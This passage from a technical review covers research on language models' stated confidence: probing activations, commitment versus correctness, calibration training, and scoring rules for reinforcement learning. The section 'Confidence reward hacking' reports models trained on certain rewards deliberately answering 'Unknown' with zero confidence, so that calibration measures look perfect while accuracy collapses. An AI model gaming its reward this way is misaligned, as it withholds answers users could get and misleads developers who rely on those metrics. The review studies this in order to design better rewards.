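In a companion study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) looked at an earlier point. They gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four options and recorded its activations after it had read the options, just before it chose one. They also recorded two measures of confidence: the probability of the chosen option, calibrated on other questions, and the confidence the model stated in a separate run.

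The table shows how much each source of information improved the prediction of the two measures. R² is the share of variance that a prediction explains, and ΔR² is the increase in R² from adding a source.

| Predicted measure | Source already used | Source added | ΔR² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Option probability | Activations | 0.27 |
| Option probability | Stated confidence | Activations | 0.45 |
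| Either measure | Activations | The other measure | Less than 0.003 |

The activations contained almost all the information that one measure gave about the other, plus much that each left out. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues conclude that both measures are partial readouts of one richer internal state. That may be right for option probability, but the activations explained at most 39% of the variance in stated confidence. Some of the remaining variance probably arises after the answer, as the experiments at the line break suggest.

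Little of the information that the model's confidence report omitted was about errors. A probe on these activations separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, compared with 0.62 for option probability.

The trivia experiments had found much weaker traces of stated confidence just before the answer, and steering there had no effect. The difference may arise because a model that has read four answer options can compare them before it chooses, while a model answering freely has no answer to evaluate yet.

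### Commitment and correctness

A model's confidence also affects whether it answers. When Kumaran, Daw and colleagues let Gemma decline to answer, it declined 66.5% of the questions when steered strongly towards low confidence and 7.0% when steered towards high confidence. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) then examines whether stated confidence predicts such decisions better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

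Each model first answered a question and stated its confidence, knowing nothing of what came next. It then saw its answer again and had to choose between committing to it, which would send it to an imaginary user, and abstaining. The measure is

gap = AUROC for commitment − AUROC for correctness

The study covered eight models, including GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 3, and four sets of questions. Across 46 combinations of model, questions, prompt and confidence format, the average gap was 0.16 for stated confidence and indistinguishable from zero for option probability.

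Even perfectly calibrated confidence can predict a model's commitment better than its correctness, so that gap in prediction doesn't by itself show that stated confidence is about something other than correctness. In an invented example, a model states confidences of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 equally often, is right at exactly those rates, and commits whenever its confidence is above 0.6. Its confidence predicts commitment with an AUROC of 1 but correctness with an AUROC of only 0.76, a gap of 0.24, because some answers at 0.9 are wrong and some at 0.3 are right.

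Kumaran tried to rule this out by removing the part of stated confidence that option probability could predict. In the four models that didn't reason before answering, the remainder still predicted commitment (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence includes a separate readiness to commit, which doesn't come from evidence for the answer.

The same data also fit a simpler explanation. A model may be estimating its own accuracy poorly, then both reporting that estimate and acting on it. The remainder would then predict commitment but not correctness. Under either explanation, the stated confidence reflects something that guides the model's behavior but predicts its errors poorly.

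Kumaran found a similar pattern inside Gemma 4 31B. Immediately after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, a probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would later abstain. A probe for correctness reached 0.66, and the two probes' directions were almost perpendicular. At the end of the question, before the answer, the probes reached only 0.68 and 0.53. Steering the model along the direction for stated confidence, after removing the part shared with option probability, also changed how often it abstained.

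Commitment is easier for a probe to predict, though, because the later decision depends on what the model computes, while correctness also depends on facts the model may not have. Comparing the correctness probe with the model's outputs is more useful. The probe did no better than stated confidence and option probability combined, so nearly all the information it found about errors was already available from outside the model. Stated confidence reflected only some of this information. Across the four models that didn't reason first, its AUROC for correctness was 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for option probability.

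### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found much more unused information. They tested three small models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) on mathematics, general knowledge and trivia. They measured each model's accuracy on a question by sampling 50 answers. In a separate prompt, they asked the model how confident it was that it could solve the problem, and told it not to solve it.

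In Qwen, a probe's predictions from activations before the solution began had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy. Another probe predicted stated confidence. The two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, so moving the activations along the accuracy direction would hardly change the confidence probe's output.

This is weaker evidence of separation than it may seem, because activations have thousands of dimensions and two random directions in such a space are almost always close to perpendicular. Miao and Ungar compared groups of ten directions and again found about as little overlap as chance would produce. But each probe came from a different prompt, which could account for some of the separation. Within the confidence prompt, the average difference between high- and low-confidence activations had a similarity of up to 0.26 with the corresponding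 difference for accuracy, so stated confidence had a weak connection with accuracy.

When Miao and Ungar asked for both a confidence and a solution in one prompt, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. They attribute this to reasoning interfering with self-assessment. But they asked for the confidence first and took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Something about the combined request other than the written solution therefore changed the activations.

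The researchers then used the accuracy probe to correct the model's reports. For each question, they steered the model just enough that the number it reported matched, on average, the accuracy the probe predicted. The table gives the expected calibration error on mathematics problems.

| Model | Ordinary stated confidence | Steered to match the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
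| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

Miao and Ungar conclude that poor calibration is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". Their probe shows that the activations contain information that the model's stated confidence leaves out. The steering is weaker evidence for their conclusion, because the probe had learned from records of right and wrong answers and supplied the number the model then stated. The same procedure could just as easily make a model state whatever confidence people expect.

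### Whether the findings conflict

The studies mostly describe different stages. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues show when a model evaluates its answer and how that evaluation reaches its stated confidence, while Kumaran shows what the stated confidence predicts. A model can evaluate its answers automatically, using more than token probabilities, but that evaluation can still predict its later decisions better than its errors. The models in Miao and Ungar's main experiments had no answer to evaluate, so their stated confidence could reflect only how hard the problem seemed.

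The studies do differ on how much information about errors a probe can find:

| Study | Model | When the activations were recorded | AUROC of the correctness probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran, Daw and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | Before choosing an option | 0.59 |
| Kumaran | Gemma 4 31B | Just after the answer | 0.66 |
| Miao and Ungar | Qwen2.5-7B | Before solving the problem | About 0.91 |

The last figure is converted from the reported effect size, on the assumption that the probe's scores are normally distributed. The type of question is a likely reason for the difference. Miao and Ungar relied heavily on mathematics problems, which vary widely in difficulty, so a probe can do well by recognizing hard problems. The two Gemma studies used questions about obscure facts. The wording of such a question may give little sign of whether the model has learned the fact, and the model may process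 a false claim it has learned much like a true one.

Most of this evidence comes from open models with 7 to 31 billion parameters, because researchers outside the big companies can't examine the activations of the leading models, which may compute their confidence differently. The commitment gap is better established across models, since Kumaran could measure it from outputs alone and included a model with 235 billion parameters.

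### Learned ways of sounding confident

None of these experiments shows how a model learned to turn its evaluation into a number. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) searched training data for the origins of stated confidence with a method called TracVC. They applied it mainly to the OLMo models, whose training data is public.

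For each question, the researchers used a keyword search to find ten training texts similar to the question and answer, and ten similar to the request for confidence and the stated number. They then estimated each text's influence on the model's response by comparing gradients, which describe how the model would have to change to make a text more probable. If the gradients for a training text and for the response point in similar directions, training on that text probably made the response more likely.

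Pairing each relevant text with each generic one gives 100 comparisons per question. The TracVC ratio is the number of comparisons in which the relevant text has more influence, divided by the number in which the generic text does. The last column of the table converts the ratio into a percentage.

| Model | Ratio | Comparisons won by relevant texts |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.78 | 44% |
| OLMo-7B | 1.16 | 54% |
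| OLMo2-7B | 1.42 | 59% |

OLMo2-13B drew more on generic talk about confidence than on relevant content, while the two smaller models did the reverse. Xia and colleagues suggest that models may learn how to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. Later training stages, such as training on human preferences, shifted the balance in different directions for different models but rarely changed which source a model drew on more. The balance may therefore depend mostly on the earlier training on general text.

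The evidence is only suggestive. All three percentages are fairly close to half, and a keyword search can miss relevant texts that use different words. Gradient comparisons are also noisy and sometimes fail to predict what would happen if developers retrained the model without a given text. When the same scores were averaged within each group, relevant texts had more influence even in OLMo2-13B. A page that repeats a popular misconception would also count as relevant, so a high ratio doesn't mean the confidence is justified.

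A more basic problem is that the ratios hardly changed when Xia and colleagues left the stated confidence out of the response (they were 0.75, 1.17 and 1.41). The researchers treat this as a sign that the method is robust, but a measure of where the stated confidence comes from should change when that confidence is removed. The ratios may mostly reflect which training texts influence how the model handles the whole exchange.

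A model's own wording can also affect its confidence. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) collected written reasoning from seven models on 21,500 multiple-choice questions. After each piece of reasoning, they added "So, the answer is" and recorded the probability the model gave to the option it chose. They then used a regression to find which phrases of one to five words were associated with high or low probability.

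In one version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, phrases such as "options hmm" were associated with higher confidence, although a reader would take them as hesitation. "Really stuck" and "perhaps" were associated with lower confidence, as people would expect. Most of the phrases associated with confidence had little or no association with accuracy. The researchers mainly measured confidence by option probability, not by what the models stated. When they used confidence that the models generated themselves, the phrases' weights correlated with the original ones at 0.34 to 0.68, depending on phrase length.

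Ozaki and colleagues tested whether the phrases cause the confidence by telling seven models to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence. Calibration error fell in six models and stayed the same in the other. But when they told the models to use those phrases, which should have made overconfidence worse, calibration error still fell in five of the seven. Part of the effect probably comes from the extra instructions. In a better test, they left the prompt alone and made the phrases less likely during generation. This reduced calibration error in several models, usually without much loss of accuracy, so the phrases probably have some effect of their own.

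### Repairing the report or restyling it

A model's activations or output probabilities often contain information about its errors that its stated confidence does not reflect, though the amount varies by task. Training could teach the model to use this information, or it could change only the numbers the model states and not what they are based on.

Suppose a model says "95%" whenever its stored evaluation is favorable, and 70% of those answers are right. Training could teach it to say "70%" in the same cases. Its calibration error on those answers would fall from 0.25 to 0, but it would be no better at telling which of them are wrong. If training changes every stated confidence this way but keeps their order, AUROC stays the same. A higher AUROC would mean the stated confidence contains new information about errors, but not necessarily that the model is drawing on its internal state. It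 might only have learned which topics it tends to get wrong.

Training a model's stated confidence to match human expectations does little to make that confidence depend on the model's stored evaluation of its own answer, because the answer doesn't affect the training target. The evaluation could still affect the model's behavior, such as whether it abstains, even if its stated confidence depends on something else.

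## Training stated confidence on correct and incorrect answers

Developers can also mark a model's answers right or wrong and train its stated confidence on those marks. The target then depends on whether the model's answer is correct, unlike a target taken from human uncertainty. If the model gets an easy-looking question wrong, its target is low even if people would be sure of the answer. In the four-question example, perfect training on these marks would produce the last rule in the table, where stated confidence equals the actual accuracy on each kind of question and the Brier score is 0.09. But developers can only mark questions whose answers they know, so the training is useful only if the model learns to recognize its likely errors on other questions.

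### Early experiments

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to write its confidence after each answer. They chose arithmetic partly because GPT-3's abilities there differed so much from people's that copying human doubt wouldn't work. They divided addition and subtraction questions into narrow types, such as sums with a certain number of digits, and used GPT-3's accuracy on each type as the target confidence for every answer of that type. These targets are crude. In the paper's example, "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low target because GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong.

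Lin and colleagues then tested GPT-3 on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. Its Brier score was 0.22, better than the 0.34 for a constant confidence chosen on the training data. On multiplication and division, it did no better than the constant. To check whether GPT-3 had only learned a simple rule, such as giving lower confidence for larger numbers, they compared it with a small statistical model that used only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. The small model did clearly worse than GPT-3 on multiplication and division, but its Brier score on the questions with several answers was less than 0.01 worse. Recognizing hard-looking arithmetic may therefore explain much of GPT-3's performance on those questions.

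In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) added an extra output to a model and trained it to predict, from the question alone, how often the model would answer correctly. After training on trivia, this output also helped identify which mathematics, programming and story-completion questions the model could answer, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated on them. The predicted chance of success rose when the researchers added a relevant source or a useful hint to the question.

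Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability, trained on different text, to test whether a model learns to recognize what it knows or only how hard questions are in general. Each model predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's, and its predictions on new questions were slightly better when it had trained on its own record of right and wrong answers instead of the other model's. Because the effect was small, much of what the models learned was probably general difficulty.

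### Why the reward needs a point for correctness

Both of these experiments trained confidence by giving the model targets to match. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer and a confidence, and receives a reward that depends on both. An obvious choice is the negative Brier score, −(q − y)², where q is the stated confidence and y is the outcome (1 or 0). The expected score splits into two parts, as it did for human targets. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

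E[−(q − y)²] = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p)

For any given answer, the model does best by stating q = p, which makes the score a proper scoring rule. But the model also chooses the answer, and the second term depends on that choice. An honest attempt with a 70% chance of being right earns −0.21 on average from that term. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0, which an honest attempt can match only if it is certain to be right.

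*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) adds a point for correctness, making the reward y − (q − y)². The expected reward for an honest attempt becomes p − p(1 − p) = p². The attempt with a 70% chance now has an expected reward of 0.49, while the deliberate error still gets 0. Honest answers that are more likely to be correct always have a higher expected reward.

The point for a correct answer has to be large enough for the scoring rule it accompanies. The table gives the expected reward for an honest attempt under four reward functions. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0 under all four, so wherever the table shows a negative number, the model would earn more by answering wrong on purpose.

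| Reward | 30% chance of being right | 60% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error only | −0.21 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Correctness and squared error | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Correctness and twice the squared error | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | −0.31 | −0.07 | 0.57 |

The logarithmic score adds ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. It is also a proper scoring rule, but its penalties have no limit, so the one point given for a correct answer can't always outweigh them.

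### Confidence reward hacking

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this kind of giving up "confidence reward hacking" and work out which rewards prevent it. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer stated with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. A model that reports its true chance of success p expects

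V(p) = p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p)

If the reward is a proper scoring rule, the slope of V is f(p) − g(p), because a tiny change in the stated confidence has no first-order effect on expected reward at the optimum. Trying harder therefore never lowers the model's expected reward if a right answer always earns at least as much as a wrong one stated with the same confidence. If the reward is one point for a correct answer minus k times the squared error of the stated confidence c, the difference between the two is 1 − k + 2kc. This is smallest at c = 0, where it equals 1 − k, so the condition requires k to be at most 1.

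Tan and colleagues trained small models with both kinds of reward. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on a modified version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The researchers had removed some of the paragraphs, so the hard questions were missing more of the evidence than the easier ones.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
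| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With twice the squared error, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts. By the end of training, models trained on hackable rewards sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A wrong answer with zero confidence is perfectly calibrated and has the best possible Brier score, so a developer who looked only at those measures would think the training had succeeded.

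The hacking didn't happen on every dataset. On BigMath, a set of mathematics problems, doubling the squared error hardly changed accuracy. On DeepMath, another set, it reduced accuracy to almost zero at every level of difficulty, although a model trained only for correctness solved 53% of the easy problems. A reward that is hackable in theory may therefore pass a test on one dataset and fail badly on the next. Tan and colleagues leave the reasons for the difference to future work.

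A developer might want a model to decline questions it is more likely than not to get wrong. When the penalty is twice the squared error, an attempt with honestly stated confidence scores better on average than declining only if its chance of success is above 50%. A developer who wants such a threshold should choose it deliberately. In these experiments it was a side effect of the scoring rule, and on DeepMath the model gave up on many problems it had well over a 50% chance of solving.

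### How much the confidence improves

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a similar version of HotpotQA and compared training with their reward to ordinary training for correctness. They also trained a second model to predict which of the ordinarily trained model's answers were right. The "Other datasets" results are averages over six question sets on different subjects.

| Test questions | Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
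|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness only, second model for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness and squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Other datasets | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Other datasets | Correctness only, second model for confidence | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
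| Other datasets | Correctness and squared error | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Most of the large fall in calibration error on HotpotQA, from 0.37 to 0.03, comes from removing blanket overconfidence. The model trained only for correctness almost always stated near-certainty. The model trained on both terms had an accuracy of 0.62, and if it had stated that as its confidence for every answer, its Brier score would have been about 0.24. Its actual score was 0.21, so giving higher confidence to the answers more likely to be right improved the score only slightly.

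The rise in AUROC is better evidence that the model learned something about individual answers, and most of it remained on the other datasets. But on HotpotQA, the average probability that the ordinarily trained model gave to the words of its answer had a slightly higher AUROC (0.72) than the trained confidence. The calibration error on other datasets is also still large, at 0.21, so someone who relied on the HotpotQA calibration error when asking about another subject would trust the confidence too much.

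### Answers that are reliably wrong

These averages don't show what happens on questions of kind B, where the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, studied such questions by training ten small open models to predict their own accuracy before answering. The questions were multiple-choice, and the models answered without written reasoning. The researchers could therefore read each model's accuracy on a question directly, as the probability it gave to the correct option. They defined output consistency as

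consistency = 1 − H / log M

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.95 and divides the rest equally. Its consistency is 0.82 whether or not that option is correct. Its accuracy is 0.95 if the option is correct and 0.02 if it isn't.

Yax and colleagues attached a linear probe to the end of each network and trained it, together with a small set of added weights, to predict the original model's accuracy. They didn't train the models to state their confidence in words. The altered networks could no longer answer questions, so each was in effect a separate estimator built from the model. The test questions came from different categories than the training questions.

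Before training, the confidence that the models stated in words had an average correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the probes' predictions had a correlation of 0.73. Training may not explain the whole difference, because the first figure comes from the models' text and the second from probes.

What the probes had learned depended on the subject. These are the correlations for one model, Qwen3.5-9B:

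| Test questions | Correlation with output consistency | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Arithmetic | 0.84 | 0.99 |

In arithmetic, the predictions followed accuracy almost perfectly. In medicine, they followed consistency more closely, and they were still high for many questions on which the model reliably chose a wrong option. The predictions also never went below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing among four options, although the model's accuracy on many questions was close to zero. A probe that can detect only how consistent the model's answers are has no basis for predicting less than 25%, because a model with no preference gives each option a 25% probability. A lower prediction would require detecting that a particular answer is wrong.

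Yax and colleagues think the difference comes from how closely the test questions resembled the training questions. The arithmetic test problems fell between two levels of difficulty that the models had trained on, while the medical test covered new topics such as ophthalmology. To check this, they tested every model on every subject. The predictions of models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. The predictions of models trained on science or medicine tracked consistency on every subject. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the closer the predictions were to consistency relative to accuracy. The models also learned to track consistency early in training and accuracy only later.

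This pattern makes sense even though the training target was accuracy throughout. If a model can't tell which of its settled answers are wrong, it can do no better than predict their average accuracy. In the four-question example, such a model would predict 0.67 for kinds A, B and C, and 0.25 for kind D.

| Rule for stated confidence | Expected calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
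| Copy output consistency | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| Learn the average accuracy at each level of consistency | 0 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| Say the actual accuracy of each kind | 0 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

The middle rule is perfectly calibrated and has a better Brier score than copied consistency, but it gives a confidence of 0.67 to kind B, where nine in ten answers are wrong. Its confidence on kind C is much more accurate than human expectation because it reflects the model's ability to answer a question people find hard. Correctness training can therefore fix one of the two mismatches with human expectation on unfamiliar subjects while leaving most of the other.

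Yax and colleagues argue that this may be unavoidable because a model learns from text that contains falsehoods, and it may hold a false belief in the same way as a true one, with nothing inside it to tell them apart. The experiment is consistent with this argument but doesn't prove it, since the models were small and had no chance to reason about an answer or look for contradictions before predicting their accuracy. Self-consistent errors also tend to be specific to one model, so a second model could catch some of them even if the first can't.

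### The shuffled-target control

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tested whether correctness training teaches a model which answers to doubt. The test used a shuffled-target control, which is a comparison model trained on the same confidence values in random order.

The experiment used Gemma 3 4B and 2,000 trivia questions. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each question and set the confidence target by how many were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli calls these "self-consistency" targets, but they measure correctness, which requires an answer key. A model that gave the same wrong answer ten times would get a target of 5% despite being perfectly consistent. Because the method trains on correctness, it doesn't show that a model can learn such confidence only from the agreement among its own answers.

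Cacioli's preregistered plan kept only the 1,107 questions on which the model's most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't train on wrong answers. This also removed nearly all the low-confidence targets, and the model learned to output 95% confidence almost every time. After seeing this failure, Cacioli added a second version that kept all 2,000 questions. The table gives the results on 1,000 other trivia questions.

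| Training | Status | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | 0.554 | 57.2% |
| Low-confidence examples filtered out | Registered in advance | 0.509 | 49.6% |
| Low-confidence examples kept | Exploratory | 0.774 | 49.7% |
| Shuffled targets | Control | 0.501 | Not reported |

The registered result is negative, and the 0.774 is exploratory. It comes from one small model and one training run, and nobody has repeated it under a plan fixed in advance. Still, it differs greatly from the result for the shuffled control, which fitted its training data equally well, so practice with the format doesn't explain the gain. The real targets contained information about which questions the model would get wrong, and the model applied some of it to new questions.

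The control can't show what kind of information that was. The model may have learned to use its own uncertainty, or it may have learned which topics it tends to fail on. Shuffling the targets prevents it from learning either one. A further control with targets from a different model of similar ability, as in the comparison by Kadavath and colleagues, would help to separate the two.

The trained model also stopped using most of the confidence scale, stating 5% on 494 questions and 95% on 498. It answered about 22% of the first group and 77% of the second correctly, so its expected calibration error was roughly 0.18 despite its good AUROC. Most of the training targets were at one end of the scale or the other, because the model usually got a question right all ten times or not at all.

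Accuracy fell by about 7.5 points whether or not the training data contained wrong answers, so imitating those answers probably wasn't the main cause. The drop does mean that training changed the answers as well as the confidence. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that wasn't part of the training, AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616 and accuracy from 54% to 77%. Training on 2,000 trivia questions is unlikely to add that much knowledge, and the answer format had also changed. Cacioli's software could read only 66 of the control model's 498 answers, so comparing with the control gives little evidence about the cause.

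### Confidence stuck at a few values

Reinforcement learning also needs examples of low confidence, but it can reward them only if the model itself produces them. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that three reasoning models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, including the wrong ones.

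For a value that the model states with probability π, the strength of the push towards it is

π × (expected reward for that value − average expected reward)

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 0.95 in 99% of its attempts and 0.30 in the other 1%. The squared-error reward is much higher on average for 0.30, but the push towards 0.30 is only about 0.004. If the model stated the two values equally often, the push would be about 0.106, or 25 times as strong.

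When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the reward from Damani and colleagues, calibration error fell during training but AUROC didn't rise. They conclude that the model moved probability among a few frequently used numbers without learning to separate right answers from wrong ones. On their benchmarks, however, AUROC averaged 0.82 over eight sets of mathematics problems after this training, compared with 0.72 for the untrained model, so concentrating probability on a few numbers limits what the model learns but doesn't prevent learning.

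To address this, they first run a round of supervised training. They sample 50 responses to each question and set each response's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's result, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30% of the responses are right, a right one gets 0.65 and a wrong one gets 0.15. The average target is still 0.30, but the model also learns to state higher confidence in right responses than in wrong ones. They then balance the data so that every confidence level appears equally often. On wrong responses, they train only the stated confidence, to avoid training the model on faulty reasoning.

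With this preparation, the average AUROC on mathematics after reinforcement learning rose from 0.82 to 0.86, and calibration error fell from 0.14 to 0.09. On other subjects, AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.71 and calibration error fell from 0.31 to 0.18. The supervised round alone cut calibration error on other subjects from 0.47 to 0.25 but lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61, so the model became less overconfident there but slightly worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

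Some of the missing information is lost only when the model writes down a single number. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) instead averaged the numbers a model could have written, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a model is nearly certain to write "9" after one answer, but after another has a 0.6 probability of writing "9" and a 0.4 probability of writing "5". It may write "9" both times, but the averages are about 9 and 7.4. The table gives AUROC on mathematics problems for three versions of Qwen3-8B, with no further training between the two columns.

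| Training | Number the model wrote | Average of possible numbers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Correctness only | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Correctness and squared error | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Reading the probabilities recovered more information from the untrained model than from the one trained to state its confidence, perhaps because training had already put some of that information into the written number. Calibration error changed much less, so the averages ranked answers better but were still often too high or too low.

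Fan and colleagues therefore reserved two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and trained the relative probability of the first as the model's confidence. This value changes smoothly with the model's parameters, so training can correct it directly, without the model first having to write a better number. On mathematics, 98.6% of the answers in the model's more confident half were correct, compared with 95.2% for training with correctness and squared error. The method also improved the answers, so not all of the difference comes from better confidence estimates. The model no longer states its confidence in words, so a developer would have to turn the probability into a number or a phrase before a reader could use it.

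### What changes inside the model

If much of the information is already present, correctness training may leave the model's internal representation alone and change only how it is turned into a number. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of this in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, using a model trained on factual questions. With q as the stated confidence, their reward is 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is the same as Damani and colleagues' reward, multiplied out. Calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy went from 34.5% to 35.8%. Stating a constant confidence equal to that final accuracy would give a Brier score of 0.23, so the model had learned to state higher confidence, on average, when it was right.

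The researchers compared the model before and after training in three ways:

- They measured how far the probability of each next token had changed. Nearly all the change was at the confidence digit, and the reasoning and the rest of the format stayed almost the same.
- They translated the activations at the confidence digit into the numbers they favored at each layer. Before training, right and wrong answers both ended up favoring high numbers. Afterwards, many wrong answers turned towards low numbers in the late layers.
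- They compared the geometry of the activations, meaning which examples lie close together and which lie far apart. The similarity score stayed close to 1, its maximum, at every layer.

Guo and colleagues conclude that training sharpened a confidence-related structure that the model already had. They trained a second version to write a marker during its reasoning whenever it was unsure. The late layers changed much more in that version, so the similarity measure can detect large changes.

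Their conclusion fits both the improvement that Fan and colleagues got without retraining and Cacioli's measurements. A probe on the middle layer of the untrained Gemma model separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.837, higher than the 0.774 that stated confidence reached after training. The model could have reached 0.774 by reporting more of what its activations already contained, without learning anything new about its errors.

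However, the similarity score can miss small changes. It depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most, and confidence might need only one direction among thousands. Training could add a little information about which topics the model tends to get wrong without noticeably changing the overall geometry. And an existing structure could encode how hard a question looks rather than whether the model knows the answer.

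When Yax and colleagues moved the probe from the end of the network to the middle, it still tracked output consistency but largely lost its ability to track accuracy on familiar questions. This suggests that consistency is available early in the network and easy to read, while the record of past successes and failures needs the later layers. Alternatively, the middle probe may track accuracy less well because it has fewer trainable layers beneath it, and so less room to memorize that record.

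If training mainly improves how well a model reads an existing signal, the benefits should carry over to new subjects, but only as far as that signal reflects the model's errors. A model that learns about particular topics can go further and identify answers that are reliably wrong, but in the experiments by Yax and colleagues this worked only on questions close to those used in training. Either kind of learning can produce a good average on ordinary test questions. To tell them apart, a developer would need questions from unfamiliar subjects on which the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

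## Training stated confidence on the model's own consistency

Unlike correctness training, training stated confidence on output consistency doesn't require the developer to know the correct answers. The developer asks the model each question several times, measures how much the answers agree, and trains the model to express a matching level of confidence. This method trains for faithfulness directly, whereas the correctness-trained models in the last section tracked consistency only as a fallback on unfamiliar subjects. However, if a model always gives the same wrong answer to a question, this method can't teach it that the answer is wrong.

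### The faithful generation score

The usual measure comes from the 2024 paper by Yona and colleagues. It divides a response into assertions and compares two numbers for each one. Decisiveness, dec(A), is the probability a reader would give assertion A after reading only the response. Confidence, conf(A), is the share of the model's other answers to the question that don't contradict A. For a response R with n assertions, the score is

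faithfulness(R) = 1 − (1/n) Σ |dec(A) − conf(A)|

Yona and colleagues sampled 20 more answers to each question, and used a language model to rate decisiveness and find contradictions.

In one of their examples, a response calls Barack Obama an American politician and then adds, "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure." Suppose readers give the first assertion a probability of 1 and the second 0.5 (these numbers are invented). None of the 20 other answers contradicts the first assertion, and two contradict the second, so the confidences are 1 and 0.90. The gaps are 0 and 0.40, which average 0.20, so the score is 0.80. The table shows how the score changes with the wording and the number of contradictions.

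| Wording of the birth year | 2 of 20 answers contradict it | 12 of 20 contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure" | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| "He was born in 1961" | 0.95 | 0.70 |

The score penalizes an unnecessary hedge as well as a missing one. The year in which Obama was actually born never enters the calculation.

A simple average of these scores over a dataset would overrate models that always sound certain. For example, a model whose confidence averages 0.90 would score 0.90 if it used firm wording throughout. Yona and colleagues therefore sort responses into ten equal bands of confidence, average the scores within each band, then average the bands with equal weight. The result is the conditional mean faithful generation score, or cMFG. A perfect match between wording and confidence scores 1, and constant firm wording scores 0.5. Researchers usually take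 0.5 to mean that a model's wording is unrelated to its uncertainty.

That interpretation is too simple. If every response has the same decisiveness d, and confidence is spread evenly over the bands, cMFG is

1 − [d² + (1 − d)²] / 2

This equals 0.5 when d is 1, but it is higher for vaguer wording.

| Wording, regardless of the model's confidence | cMFG |
|---|---|
| Always certain | 0.50 |
| Certain or dismissive, at random | 0.50 |
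| Any level of decisiveness, at random | 0.67 |
| Always half sure | 0.75 |

A model could therefore raise its cMFG from 0.5 to 0.75 by adding "possibly" to everything. To show that the model hedges in the right places, a researcher also needs a correlation or a comparison with shuffled hedges.

### What prompting achieves

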